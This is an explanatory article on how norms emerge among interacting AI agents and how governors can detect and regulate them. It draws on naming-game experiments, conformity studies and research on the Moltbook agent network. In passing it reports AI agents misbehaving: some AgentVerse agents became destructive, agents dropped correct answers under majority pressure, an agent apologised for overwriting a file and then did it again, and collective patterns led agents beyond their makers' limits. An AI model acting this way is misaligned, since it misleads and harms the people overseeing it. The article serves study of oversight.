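# Governing norms and behaviours that emerge among interacting AI agents

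## What emerges when AI agents interact, and who governs it

When many AI agents share a channel, a market or a workspace, they can settle into patterns of behaviour that nobody designed. Some of these patterns are useful, such as a common way of naming files. Others waste money or lead agents to exceed limits their makers set. Governing them means noticing a pattern, deciding whether it matters and, if it does, changing the rules the agents act under. The subject draws on philosophy, economics, law and an older branch of computer science. Since 2026, researchers have also had real incidents to study, including the message boards that OpenAI's agents improvised. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) sees norms and a loose hierarchy on those boards, but no proven means of enforcing either.

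An AI agent is a language model that plans, acts through tools and observes the results in a loop, with some freedom to choose its steps. For example, an agent asked to renew a car insurance policy might compare quotes, fill in a form and try another insurer if the form fails. Engineers build such an agent from a model and a "harness", the ordinary program code that writes the model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps its records (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook). The harness matters for governance because much of an agent's information about other agents comes through it. Changing what the harness stores or shows can change how agents treat one another, even if the model stays the same.

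An agent population is a set of agents that can affect one another, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, ten thousand shopping agents trying to buy the same concert tickets form a population, even if their owners have never met. This definition is deliberately broad. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, reserve the word "society" for populations whose members have their own objectives, act with real autonomy under shared rules, and interact in large numbers over time. They argue that no existing system fully qualifies. People who govern AI agents cannot wait for one that does, because even two interacting agents can cause problems.

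### Why the group is more than its members

In this invented example, two hospitals, North and South, each use an agent to buy surgical gloves every week from the same supplier. The first order of the week includes the cost of setting up the production run, so the second is cheaper. If the orders arrive at the same moment, the supplier rejects both. Both agents have the same instructions to keep the shelves stocked, pay as little as possible and avoid clashing orders. Each can order immediately or wait until the other's order appears in the supplier's order book. The table lists the benefit to North first, then to South.

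| | South orders at once | South waits |
|---|---|---|
| **North orders at once** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **North waits** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists know these numbers from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), in which a phone call drops and each person must decide whether to call back. Each would rather the other paid for the call, but either would rather pay than not talk. If the agents have no shared history and choose at random, the only equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its odds, is for each to order at once with probability one third. They then fail to coordinate in an average of five weeks out of nine (both wait in four and both order in one), and each gets an average benefit of two thirds. Any settled order of play is better for both agents, since even the one that goes first gets 1.

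So one would expect the agents to settle into a fixed sequence. In the first week their orders clash. In the second, both wait and the shelves run low. In the third, North happens to order first, South follows a day later, and both harnesses record that it worked. From then on, North leads and South waits. Nobody told either agent to do this, and each has followed its instructions throughout. Then one week North has enough gloves and orders nothing, so South keeps waiting for North's order and a ward runs out.

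An inspector would find no fault in South's instructions, and South's log shows only a careful buyer watching the order book. The pattern is in how the two agents interact. Lee and colleagues make the general point that collective behaviour "cannot be reliably inferred solely from the individual agents".

Real agents get stuck in a similar way. *DPBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on an old computer science puzzle in which diners around a table each need two forks and share one with each neighbour. If everyone picks up one fork and keeps it, nobody eats. When five agents acted at once and could not talk, the share of runs ending in this deadlock ranged from 25 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 90 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agents acted one at a time, four of the six models tested never deadlocked. Prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to take the forks in a fixed order brought its rate to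 zero. Newer models have since replaced both of these, and the rates may well have changed, but the results show that the same model can fail or succeed depending on how the encounter is arranged. Such a deadlock is a failure to coordinate, though, and not yet a norm.

### Norms, conventions and what holds them in place

A norm is a regular pattern of behaviour in a group, sustained by how members react to conformity and deviation, where other patterns were possible. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) gives the example of how close people stand in conversation. Brushing teeth in the morning is a shared habit rather than a norm. Nearly everyone does it, but as *Social Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) points out, nobody does it because they expect others to. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) borrows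 a similar example from animal research, in which all the animals in a dry landscape drink at the same water hole because of the landscape rather than a norm.

A convention is a norm that solves a coordination problem, where members mainly need to match. Which side of the road to drive on is the standard example. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, asks the reader to imagine drivers who had to get out and negotiate each time two vehicles met. The philosopher David Lewis gave the stricter analysis in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view. For Lewis, a regularity is a convention when:

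- everyone conforms to it and expects the others to conform;
- their preferences among the possible outcomes roughly agree;
- everyone wants any remaining person to conform, provided the rest do;
- the same would have held for some other regularity that rules this one out.

All of this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Expectations and common knowledge are hard to look for in a language model, so Anagnou and Salge work from behaviour alone. On their account, an agent has a stake in something if its behaviour changes when that thing is threatened, and others can maintain a norm if they can affect that stake. This doesn't require settling whether the agent "really" cares. The approach is also more usable for a governor, because logs record what agents do.

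Philosophers also dispute whether conventions need enforcement. Lewis thought they would tend to attract it, because people reproach or distrust someone who acts against everyone's preferences, including his own. Margaret Gilbert replied that enforcement isn't necessary, since a group could keep to a convention without ever punishing a breach. Gilbert's view is more useful in practice, because the direct consequences of a breach can be enough to deter it. A driver who strays to the wrong side of the road meets oncoming traffic. If South orders early, its order collides with North's and South gets nothing, even though North has only carried on as usual. An investigator who looks only for punishments will miss patterns like these.

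A sanction is a penalty or reward given in response to observed conduct, such as a glare at someone on a loud phone call in a quiet railway carriage, or a tip for good service. A guardrail is any technical or institutional limit on what agents may do, singly or together. The daily limit on a cash card is an example, and it works whether or not anyone is watching. In the glove case, a guardrail could stop either agent from holding back an order for more than two days. A sanction could charge a hospital's purchasing budget each time a shelf ran empty.

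A norm can be stable without being good. The glove convention favours South every week, but it is stable because North would only lose by breaking it alone. Human norms can also persist even when they are inefficient and widely disliked.

### Designed norms and emergent ones

An emergent norm arises from interaction without a designer writing it. In many offices, for example, people keep the chairs they happened to take at the first weekly meeting, and a newcomer who sits in someone else's chair soon learns that it is taken. A no-smoking rule, by contrast, is a designed norm.

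Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which programs interact with one another, have worked on both designed and emergent norms for decades. They wrote designed norms as formal rules that a program could process directly. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must pay a fee if it enters a park, and likens such rules to the laws of physics in a simulated world. To study emergent norms, researchers let simple programs interact and observed what formed. Van Duijn and colleagues trace this research to Robert Axelrod's 1986 work, in which cooperation and norms arose among self-interested agents, and to Luc Steels's 1995 naming game, in which pairs of agents built up a shared vocabulary without central coordination. Researchers usually declared a norm emergent once a set share of the population had adopted it, and according to Anagnou and Salge,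 that share ranged from 35 to 100 per cent. The measure made sense when experimenters had built the agents and knew how behaviour spread among them, but nobody quite knows how it spreads among language models. These models get their rules as ordinary sentences, such as an instruction to communicate politely, and each model has to interpret them. Populations of language models have since played the naming game and reached conventions of their own. Other recent work tries to steer which norms emerge. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) cites a study in which agents established a norm faster by stating or hinting at it than by punishment alone.

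In practice the two kinds mix. AgentVerse, a system from 2023, gave its agents fixed roles and a four-stage procedure for solving problems. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the agents still began to offer each other help and to conform when others criticised them, and some became destructive. Governors should expect behaviour they didn't specify, even when they have written every role and step.

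Unlike the older programs, language models have absorbed an enormous record of human conduct, so a population of them may display a pattern that its members brought with them. An emulated regularity is conduct that a model reproduces from human text or training without its present group maintaining it. In Project Sid, a simulation of up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, agents took up trades such as farming and mining and kept to collective rules on taxation. Human writing contains many descriptions of such trades and taxes, and van Duijn and colleagues caution that such results may owe more to retrieval than to emergence. The difference affects which remedy will work, because cutting the links between agents may dissolve a norm that the group maintains but will do little about a habit that each agent has from training.

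### Operators and governors

In a population of AI agents, an operator is a person who directs or approves an agent's individual actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for the most hands-on of five roles a user can take. In that paper, the operator makes most of the decisions and long-term plans, while the collaborator, consultant, approver and observer leave progressively more to the agent. The wider sense is more convenient for populations because people who dictate actions and people who approve them both see one action at a time.

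A governor is a person who sets, enforces and revises the rules that many agents act under, and who decides on exceptions. Whoever writes the purchasing rules for a whole chain of shops is a governor, while a manager who approves one shop's stock orders is an operator. Lee and colleagues write that such rules have to settle which actions are permitted, what information agents can see, how to resolve conflicts, and what follows from a violation. One person may hold both jobs, but doing the operator's job well does not get the governor's job done. A buyer at North and a buyer at South could each have good reason to approve every glove order, and the ward could still run out of gloves.

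### Two senses of precedent

The word "precedent" has two meanings here, and discussions of AI agents easily slide from one to the other.

A precedent among agents is past conduct that they follow because others did it. South waits in the fourth week because North went first in the third, though nobody judged whether that arrangement was right. Young describes conventions as often emerging as many such precedents accumulate, partly by chance, so a few early accidents can decide which of several workable patterns a group ends up with.

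For those who govern, a precedent is a first case whose handling sets how people handle later cases of the same kind. If a landlord lets one tenant keep a dog, the next tenant who wants one will point to that decision. Courts have developed the idea furthest. In the English and American traditions, a court must generally follow a binding ruling even if it thinks the ruling was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* contrasts courts with private individuals, who normally feel free to decide afresh if they come to doubt an earlier choice. Following precedent is also more than looking up similar cases for guidance, as *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* argues. Decision makers can ignore a helpful comparison, but they are bound by a precedent even when they disagree with it.

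The law has ways of softening this. A later court may "distinguish" the earlier case by pointing to a new fact and ruling more narrowly. For example, if one court has held that someone who received trust property as a gift, in breach of the trust, must give it back, another may let a recipient keep such property if she had already borrowed against it in good faith. The scope of the first ruling can also be open to interpretation. When a person fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it, the court held the manufacturer liable. That decision could be read as applying only to drinks, or to any article that can injure people if carelessly made. Whoever rules on the glove agents will likewise have to choose whether the ruling covers only waiting for a rival's order or every form of turn-taking that agents arrange without their owners' knowledge.

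Either kind of precedent can exist without the other. Thousands of agents may copy a practice that nobody has ever ruled on, and a ruling on something one agent did once, and no other agent repeated, may stand for years.

The central question is when governors should respond to a precedent among agents by setting one of their own. An early ruling can tie a governor's successors to a judgement based on three weeks of glove orders, about a pattern that might have disappeared on its own. Delay is also risky. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that norms which emerge without explicit oversight may become entrenched and exclude agents that do not conform. Operators who see a practice go unchallenged also have some reason to think it is allowed.

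For the two hospitals, the work would run roughly as follows. Someone has to detect the pattern, which takes both sides' records and a way to tell a norm from a coincidence, such as the three tests that Anagnou and Salge propose. Someone then has to judge whether this is a first case that deserves a ruling. Next, people assign roles, choosing what to decide themselves and what to leave to software. They can then set limits, such as a maximum wait, and adjust incentives. For example, if the supplier split the set-up cost evenly, neither agent would gain by holding back, though both would still have to avoid a clash. People need to test the new arrangement before relying on it and keep watching it once it is in use. Because the hospitals have different owners, all of this depends on the governance tier, meaning how much common authority binds the agents, and on coordination between people who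 may share no rules.

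## Finding out whether a norm has formed

Suppose North goes first in the glove orders for eight weeks in a row. The two agents may have formed a norm, or their owners may have set them up so that North always goes first. A governor needs to know which before choosing a remedy. Anagnou and Salge offer a procedure for finding out, which requires a record of what the agents did and the ability to run them again under altered conditions.

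### Three tests

Each part of the definition of a norm gives a test.

| Test | What the investigator does | What a "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| **Regularity:** does variation in the conduct shrink? | Compares how much the agents' behaviour differs early on and later | There is no pattern to explain |
| **Maintenance:** does the pattern vanish when agents can no longer affect what others have at stake? | Removes the costs and benefits that agents can bring on one another | A fixed environment produces the pattern, or the agents brought it with them from training (an emulated regularity) |
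| **Rerun:** do repeated runs settle on different outcomes? | Starts the group afresh many times under similar conditions | The way the agents interact forces a single outcome |

In the glove case, the regularity test is easy to apply because the sequence in which the hospitals ordered varied in the first weeks and then settled. To test for maintenance, an investigator could give each hospital its own supplier, so that neither hospital's order can clash with the other's or make it cheaper. If South still waits until North has ordered, the risk of a clash can't be the reason. South may be waiting because its stock figures arrive a day late, which would be a fixed feature of the environment. For the rerun test, the investigator could start fifty fresh pairs of agents. If South leads in some pairs and North in others, the pattern is a norm. If North leads in all fifty, something forces that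 result, such as a harness that starts North's agent a minute earlier.

A pattern that fails the maintenance test may still be a norm, because some norms outlive their enforcement. People who learned as children not to put their elbows on the table may keep their elbows off it long after anyone would scold them. Anagnou and Salge count such a pattern as a norm if the same group once maintained it, so the investigator has to check the group's history as well as its present.

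The rerun test is needed because social pressure can push every group to the same behaviour. High-frequency trading firms make money by reacting to price changes before their rivals do. A dedicated cable cut a signal's round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. No firm would pay for this without competitors, so the pressure is social. Yet every market with the same trading rules ends up in the same race, because a firm that held back would lose to the first one that didn't. By contrast, a survey of more than 300 villages in India found that nearly all sharecropping contracts within a village split the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

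The number of reruns also matters. If an alternative outcome occurs in one run in twenty on average, a set of forty runs will miss it about one time in eight.

### The naming game, round by round

The best-known experiment to put through these tests is in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). The researchers repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24, all running the same language model. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the names matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its own last five encounters and told it to maximise its points. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a population, so nothing in it encouraged agreement across the whole group.

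The agents still reached agreement: several names were about equally popular at first, and then one rapidly took over. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole population shared one name by about the fifteenth round, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

A version with only two names, Q and M, shows how one name wins. The researchers measured how often a Llama 3.1 agent picked each name after every likely sequence of early encounters. With no memory, it picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After a match it almost always repeated the winning name, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. The table applies these measurements to an invented example in which four agents, by chance, have no matches for two rounds.

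| Agent | First round | Second round | Chance of picking M in the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | picks M, meets Q | picks Q, meets M | 84.8% |
| 2 | picks Q, meets M | picks M, meets Q | 54.9% |
| 3 | picks M, meets Q | picks Q, meets M | 84.8% |
| 4 | picks Q, meets M | picks M, meets Q | 54.9% |

So far, each name has received two of the four picks in both rounds, and every agent has lost 100 points. But agents 1 and 3, which began with M, are very likely to return to it, while agents 2 and 4 are slightly more likely to stay with M than to return to Q. On average, M will get 2.8 of the next four picks. Matches on M therefore become more common than matches on Q, and each match on M makes the agents involved nearly certain to use it again. Undecided agents then meet M more often, and M's lead grows until nobody uses Q.

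Anagnou and Salge conclude that the ten-name convention is a norm because variation shrinks, agents can raise or lower one another's scores, and different runs settle on different names, although some names win far more often than others. The evidence for maintenance is the weakest, because they infer it from the rules of the game, and Flint Ashery and colleagues did not try removing the points. After its first encounter, an agent nearly always picks the name its partner just used, whether or not their names matched. An agent that only copied its last partner would do the same with no points at stake. A run without points would show how much the convention depends on them.

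### A bias that no single agent has

The tilt towards M is an example of what the researchers call collective bias, a preference that appears in the group even though its members show none when tested alone. Llama 3.1 agents chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 first picks and Q in the other 4,921, yet all 40 of their populations settled on M. Llama 3 agents first picked M slightly less often than Q, and all 40 of their populations also settled on M. The split was 36 to 4 with Llama 2 and 26 to 14 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude result is weaker evidence, since fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

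An individual preference can also carry over to the group. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A from the start, and every population settled on it. Testing a single agent would have predicted that result, but not the preference for M. Fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions, doesn't seem to be the cause, because Flint Ashery and colleagues found a similar bias in a version of Llama 3.1 that had not gone through it.

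These results also make it harder to say whether the convention is a norm. In the two-name game, Llama 3 populations chose M over Q in all 40 runs, and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40. On the rerun test, both look like forced outcomes. Between F and J, however, the same model's runs split 24 to 16, which passes the test. So one model playing one game can form a norm with one pair of names but not with another, and a governor should test the actual options the agents will face.

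### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a population had agreed on a name, the researchers tried to overturn the agreement. They filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one name, then added agents that always picked the other, which they call a committed minority. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest. The "strong" name, M, is the one populations tended to reach by themselves, and the "weak" name is Q.

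| Model | Population | Needed to overturn the strong name | Needed to overturn the weak name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A single stubborn agent among 48 could overturn the weak name in a Llama 3 population. In a Llama 2 population, overturning the strong name took stubborn agents making up two thirds of the group. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weak name without any stubborn agents. These counts are rough because each rests on at most ten runs, and on three for Llama 3. For most of the models, the researchers also counted a convention as overturned only if it fell within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time.

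In a comparable laboratory experiment with people, a minority of about 25 per cent was enough to overturn a convention. Newer results suggest that AI agents do not share this threshold. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models and could estimate a threshold for seven, all outside the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. The threshold was 20 per cent for two of these models and 30 per cent or more for the other five. In two of the remaining models, no minority of any size tested overturned the convention.

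A governor therefore can't rely on a safe threshold taken from people or from another model, and has to measure it for the model in use. The governor has to measure it in both directions, because a convention that is easy to replace with a better one may also be easy for an intruder to replace with a worse one.

### Why a small test can mislead about a large deployment

Most of these populations had 24 agents, but a company may deploy thousands. Members of the same research team varied the population size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They used four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "short" and "tall", with the same points and five-encounter memory as before.

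Running thousands of language models through long games costs too much, so the researchers used simulated agents instead. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five encounters has only 1,365 possible memory states. For each state, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would pick each word, and the simulated agents chose words according to those probabilities. The results closely matched those from live models in the three combinations of model and word pair that the researchers ran both ways.

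As populations grew, they settled on one particular word of the two more often. When GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent. Above a threshold size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. This happened with only two agents when Llama 3.1 chose between "short" and "tall", but took about ten thousand simulated agents when Alibaba's QwQ-32B chose between "Black" and "White".

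This is because luck matters less in a large group. In a small one, a few early chance matches on one word can fill most agents' memories with it before any slight preference takes effect. Suppose each agent independently has a 56 per cent chance of picking M, roughly the rate for Llama 3.1 agents by their third encounter. Q would still get more picks than M about one time in five among 24 agents, but less than one time in ten thousand among 1,000 agents.

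For very large populations, Flint and colleagues describe the process with an equation that leaves luck out entirely:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k. P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i will be in state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term subtracts the agents that leave state k, and the double sum adds those that enter it. The equation is deterministic, so populations that start with the same shares end with the same shares.

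In many cases, the equation shows that agreement on the losing word would also be stable if the population started there. But a large population that starts with empty memories never reaches it. Anagnou and Salge count an alternative only if a group can reach it from similar starting conditions. By their rerun test, the same convention is a norm in a small population but a forced outcome in a large one.

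A small test can therefore mislead in several ways. It may show a variety of outcomes when the full deployment will have only one, repeated everywhere the company uses the system. It may also suggest the wrong norm. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Or it may show agreement that a larger population won't reach, as large Llama 3.1 populations often failed to agree on "old" or "young". Testing several population sizes and looking for a trend is safer than testing one, although a trend can't show exactly where a threshold lies.

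Real deployments also differ from these experiments in their mix of models and in which agents interact, not only in size. Every population so far contained copies of one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models in naming games across seven model families and found that the stronger model's convention took over. If so, adding a few agents that run a stronger model could change a convention the other agents had formed. The experiments also paired agents at random, whereas agents at work tend to deal with the same few partners. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) has begun to study this by placing the same kind of simulated agents in networks.

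### Following a majority that cannot react

Language models also follow majorities when there is no group to maintain a norm. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line if everyone else in the room had given it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues adapted his experiment for four small open models in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024). Each model first answered a question alone. If it answered correctly, the researchers asked again in a new prompt that listed several other "participants", all giving the same wrong answer.

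The models often abandoned the right answer, and did so more often as the number of participants grew. They were also more likely to abandon it when they had started out less confident. When the participants gave randomly chosen answers instead of a unanimous one, adding more participants made little difference. So the models were responding to the agreement and not just to a longer prompt.

Copying others when unsure can be sensible, since they may know something. To separate this from copying to fit in, *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used a question with no right answer. A model had to vote on whether a meeting room should display an apple or a banana. The prompt gave it a private preference and told it that the colleagues it had asked all wanted the other fruit. In some prompts the ballot was secret, and in others everyone would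 see the model's name beside its vote.

Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot, but it conformed much more once the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Telling the models that their colleagues would keep working with them also raised conformity in four of the six. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama models tested, did not conform under any of these conditions.

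Such results fail the maintenance test, so they do not show that a norm of going along with the group has formed. The colleagues are lines of text that cannot reward the model, punish it or change their minds. Anagnou and Salge therefore class this conformity as an emulated regularity, which the model picked up from human writing.

In one study, language models chose between product descriptions written by people and by language models, and they favoured the machine-written ones more often than human judges did. A hundred purchasing agents with this preference would tend to make the same choices even if they had never interacted.

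A regularity that agents emulate from their training can still become a norm. Bito and colleagues found that conformity depends on how others are expected to react, which suggests that real agents could strengthen it by reacting. If agents in a shared workspace began to pass less work to those who disagreed, they would be maintaining a pattern that each had brought from training. Nobody has yet run the three tests on such a group. However, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly the majority influenced agents in groups of 20 to 500. This influence held steady or rose slightly with group size, while the agents' own bias towards one answer tended to weaken.

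The experiments also suggest two easy remedies. Zhu and colleagues found that adding one participant who gave a different answer reduced conformity, even though that answer was also wrong. The effect was large for the models that conformed most. The apple and banana votes suggest that secret ballots would help with many models. A governor can try either remedy during the investigation, because neither depends on knowing whether the pattern is a norm.

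### Errors to watch for

The most common error is to overlook incentives that the experimenters supplied. In the naming game, they prompted agents to maximise their points, and theorists already knew that rewarding matches tends to produce conventions. The experiment shows that language models can sustain a norm when someone gives them a reason to, but it provides little evidence about the norms they would form for their own reasons.

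Most agents at work have no explicit score. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent whose firm tells it to "get a good deal", while its training also inclines it to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Nobody can tell in advance which it will treat as more important. Anagnou and Salge suggest running the same situation with and without an explicit score, since any difference would show what the agents bring with them. They also suggest replaying logs from a live system with some of the links between agents cut, which would be a maintenance test on the agents' real work.

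Another possibility is that the models recognise the game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the naming game to 14 models and asked them what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating the same name as the best move after a match. Many also predicted that all the players would end up agreeing. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the apparent convention could just be the models reproducing social science from their training data. Using random characters as names wouldn't prevent this, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable.

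In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original researchers also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. The models always answered one player. Agents that believed this and always kept their first successful name would have split the population into pairs, each with its own name. The researchers add that a memorised script can't explain why stubborn minorities succeed, or why Llama 3.1 populations abandon a name that everyone already shares.

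The reply is convincing about the behaviour of the group. An agent can know that coordination games end in agreement without knowing which name to pick, and that knowledge gives it no reason to drop a name that works. But the habits of individual agents, such as repeating a name after a match, may well come from training, and they might not appear in a task that looks nothing like a game. Anyone governing agents therefore has a reason to test them on the work they will do.

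The last error is to rely on what agents say. An agent that has overwritten a colleague's file may apologise, promise to check next time and then overwrite another. Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may respond to sanctions in this way, though they haven't tested how often it happens. If a harsher penalty only makes the apology longer, the penalty isn't affecting anything the agent has at stake. Investigators should therefore base all three tests on actions, such as files overwritten or orders placed. This is hardest where agents mostly talk, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

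## Reading the evidence from a live network: Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit, that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called "submolts", while people are only meant to watch. *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, told his own agent to build it. Within days the site had a religion called Crustafarianism, manifestos against humanity and talk of a secret language, and some observers took these as signs of a society forming. Some researchers who then looked for norms there found communities that enforce their own rules, while others found agents that hardly affect one another.

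The site is still running but is much less active. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 124,000 active agents in the busiest week and fewer than a tenth as many by early October, when agents were still writing roughly 10,000 posts a day. In February, OpenAI hired the creator of OpenClaw, the software most of the agents run on, and Meta has taken an interest in Moltbook itself.

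### How posts reached the site

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that keeps running on its owner's computer. A timer called the "heartbeat" wakes the agent at intervals. Once the owner has installed Moltbook, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Agents with thousands of different owners were therefore following the same instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) points out that Moltbook could rewrite these instructions at any time.

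An agent's owner could tell it what to post, and anyone with its API key, a kind of password for programs, could also post under its name. In the first days, an unsecured database exposed about 1.5 million of these keys. The security firm Wiz, which found the database, also found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Most of these agents never posted or commented. De Marzo and colleagues found only about 185,000 that had.

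So Moltbook's public record shows which account posted something, but not whether a person or an agent decided to post it.

### What each study counted

Three more studies looked for norms or the adaptation that norms require. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) studied how agents reply to instructions. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared styles of posting and complaints about spam. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined whether taking part changes an agent's later posts.

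| Study | Data | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments | Replies containing warning words, which they call norm enforcement | More warnings under posts that contain instructions |
| Feng, Huang and colleagues | 148,000 agents and 1 million posts over a month | Clusters of similar posts that a language model judged to show a norm, and complaints about spam | Norms in 130 of 189 communities, with enforcement |
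| Li, Li and Zhou | Agents with at least 10 posts, on a site with over 2 million registered | Change in an agent's posts after votes or after commenting | No more change than chance would produce |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days | Replies, votes, staying on topic, and reactions to new instructions | Little social behaviour, but quick reactions to enforced limits |
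| De Marzo and colleagues | 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments over eight months | Statistical patterns of activity, with no claim about norms | Mostly similar to human sites |

The studies reached different conclusions largely because they measured different things. A community can have similar posts, or members who object to one another's posts, without having a norm.

### Why similar posts are weak evidence

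Feng, Huang and colleagues used software to group each community's posts into clusters by meaning. They then used a language model to assess whether the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster showed a clear norm. The model classified 406 of the 861 clusters as showing one.

To check these judgements, the researchers used posts from a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. Every such post contains the same kind of code snippet, so a simple text search can find them all. These posts made up 57 per cent of all posts in the data and 96 per cent of those on 9 February. The snippet appeared in nearly all posts in the clusters that the model described as belonging to the scheme, and in almost none of the posts in other clusters.

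The check shows that the model can recognise a shared format, but not that a community maintains it. The mbc-20 posts probably look alike because a program has to read them, in which case nobody needs to praise a correct post or object to a faulty one.

A community's posts can also become more alike, as if local norms were forming, without any member changing how it writes. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 communities for about 18 weeks. Posts grew more similar in 23 of them, although the trend was statistically significant in only 12, and eight communities clearly went the other way. Most pairs of communities also drifted apart in vocabulary. But the agents that stayed longest did not change how they wrote. Newcomers tended to arrive already writing like the community they joined, and those that fitted in stayed active longer.

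Shared instructions can produce the same appearance. Before an outage in early February, about 17 per cent of posts used phrases such as "my human" for an agent's owner, which looks like a local custom. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) traced the wording to Moltbook's own instruction file, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today".

This is a general problem with field data. Anagnou and Salge explain that an observer can measure how much agents' actions vary together, but has to intervene to measure influence. Agents that read the same file or run on the same model will act alike even if they never read one another's posts.

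Zerhoudi and colleagues came closest to an intervention, because Moltbook changed its instructions six times while they were collecting data. They dated each change using archived copies of the instruction files. Limits on posting and content filters changed behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist, and a new checklist in March halved the number of posts per day. Much of what the agents had in common therefore came from Moltbook, and editing one file could change it.

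The patterns that De Marzo and colleagues found are further still from norms. For example, a ten-hour-old post gets new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter. This slowdown needs no enforcement, since it would happen if agents read mostly new posts. One still unexplained difference from people is that a discussion twice as long had only about 73 per cent more upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would have about twice as many.

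### Complaints without consequences

Two of the studies did find agents reacting to behaviour they objected to. As the mbc-20 posts spread, Feng, Huang and colleagues found 886 posts discussing them in communities unrelated to trading. Of these, 305 were complaints, including one that described its author's feed as "90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the format of the code snippets). Some complaints came from communities the spam had not reached.

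To study instructions, Manik and Wang called a post "action-inducing" if it contained even one term from a list that included "use", "run", "should" and "how to", and 18.4 per cent of posts did. They counted a reply as norm enforcement if it contained a term such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Most replies were neutral, but warnings were more common under action-inducing posts than under other posts.

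The word lists are crude enough that "You should see this sunset" would count as action-inducing, so the 18.4 per cent figure does not measure dangerous advice. The warnings may also be an emulated regularity, because a model trained to be cautious would probably warn about a risky command in any setting.

A more serious gap is that neither team followed what happened next. Manik and Wang had no data on whether agents carried out the instructions and did not test whether agents that were warned posted fewer instructions. Feng, Huang and colleagues did not test whether complaints reduced the spam.

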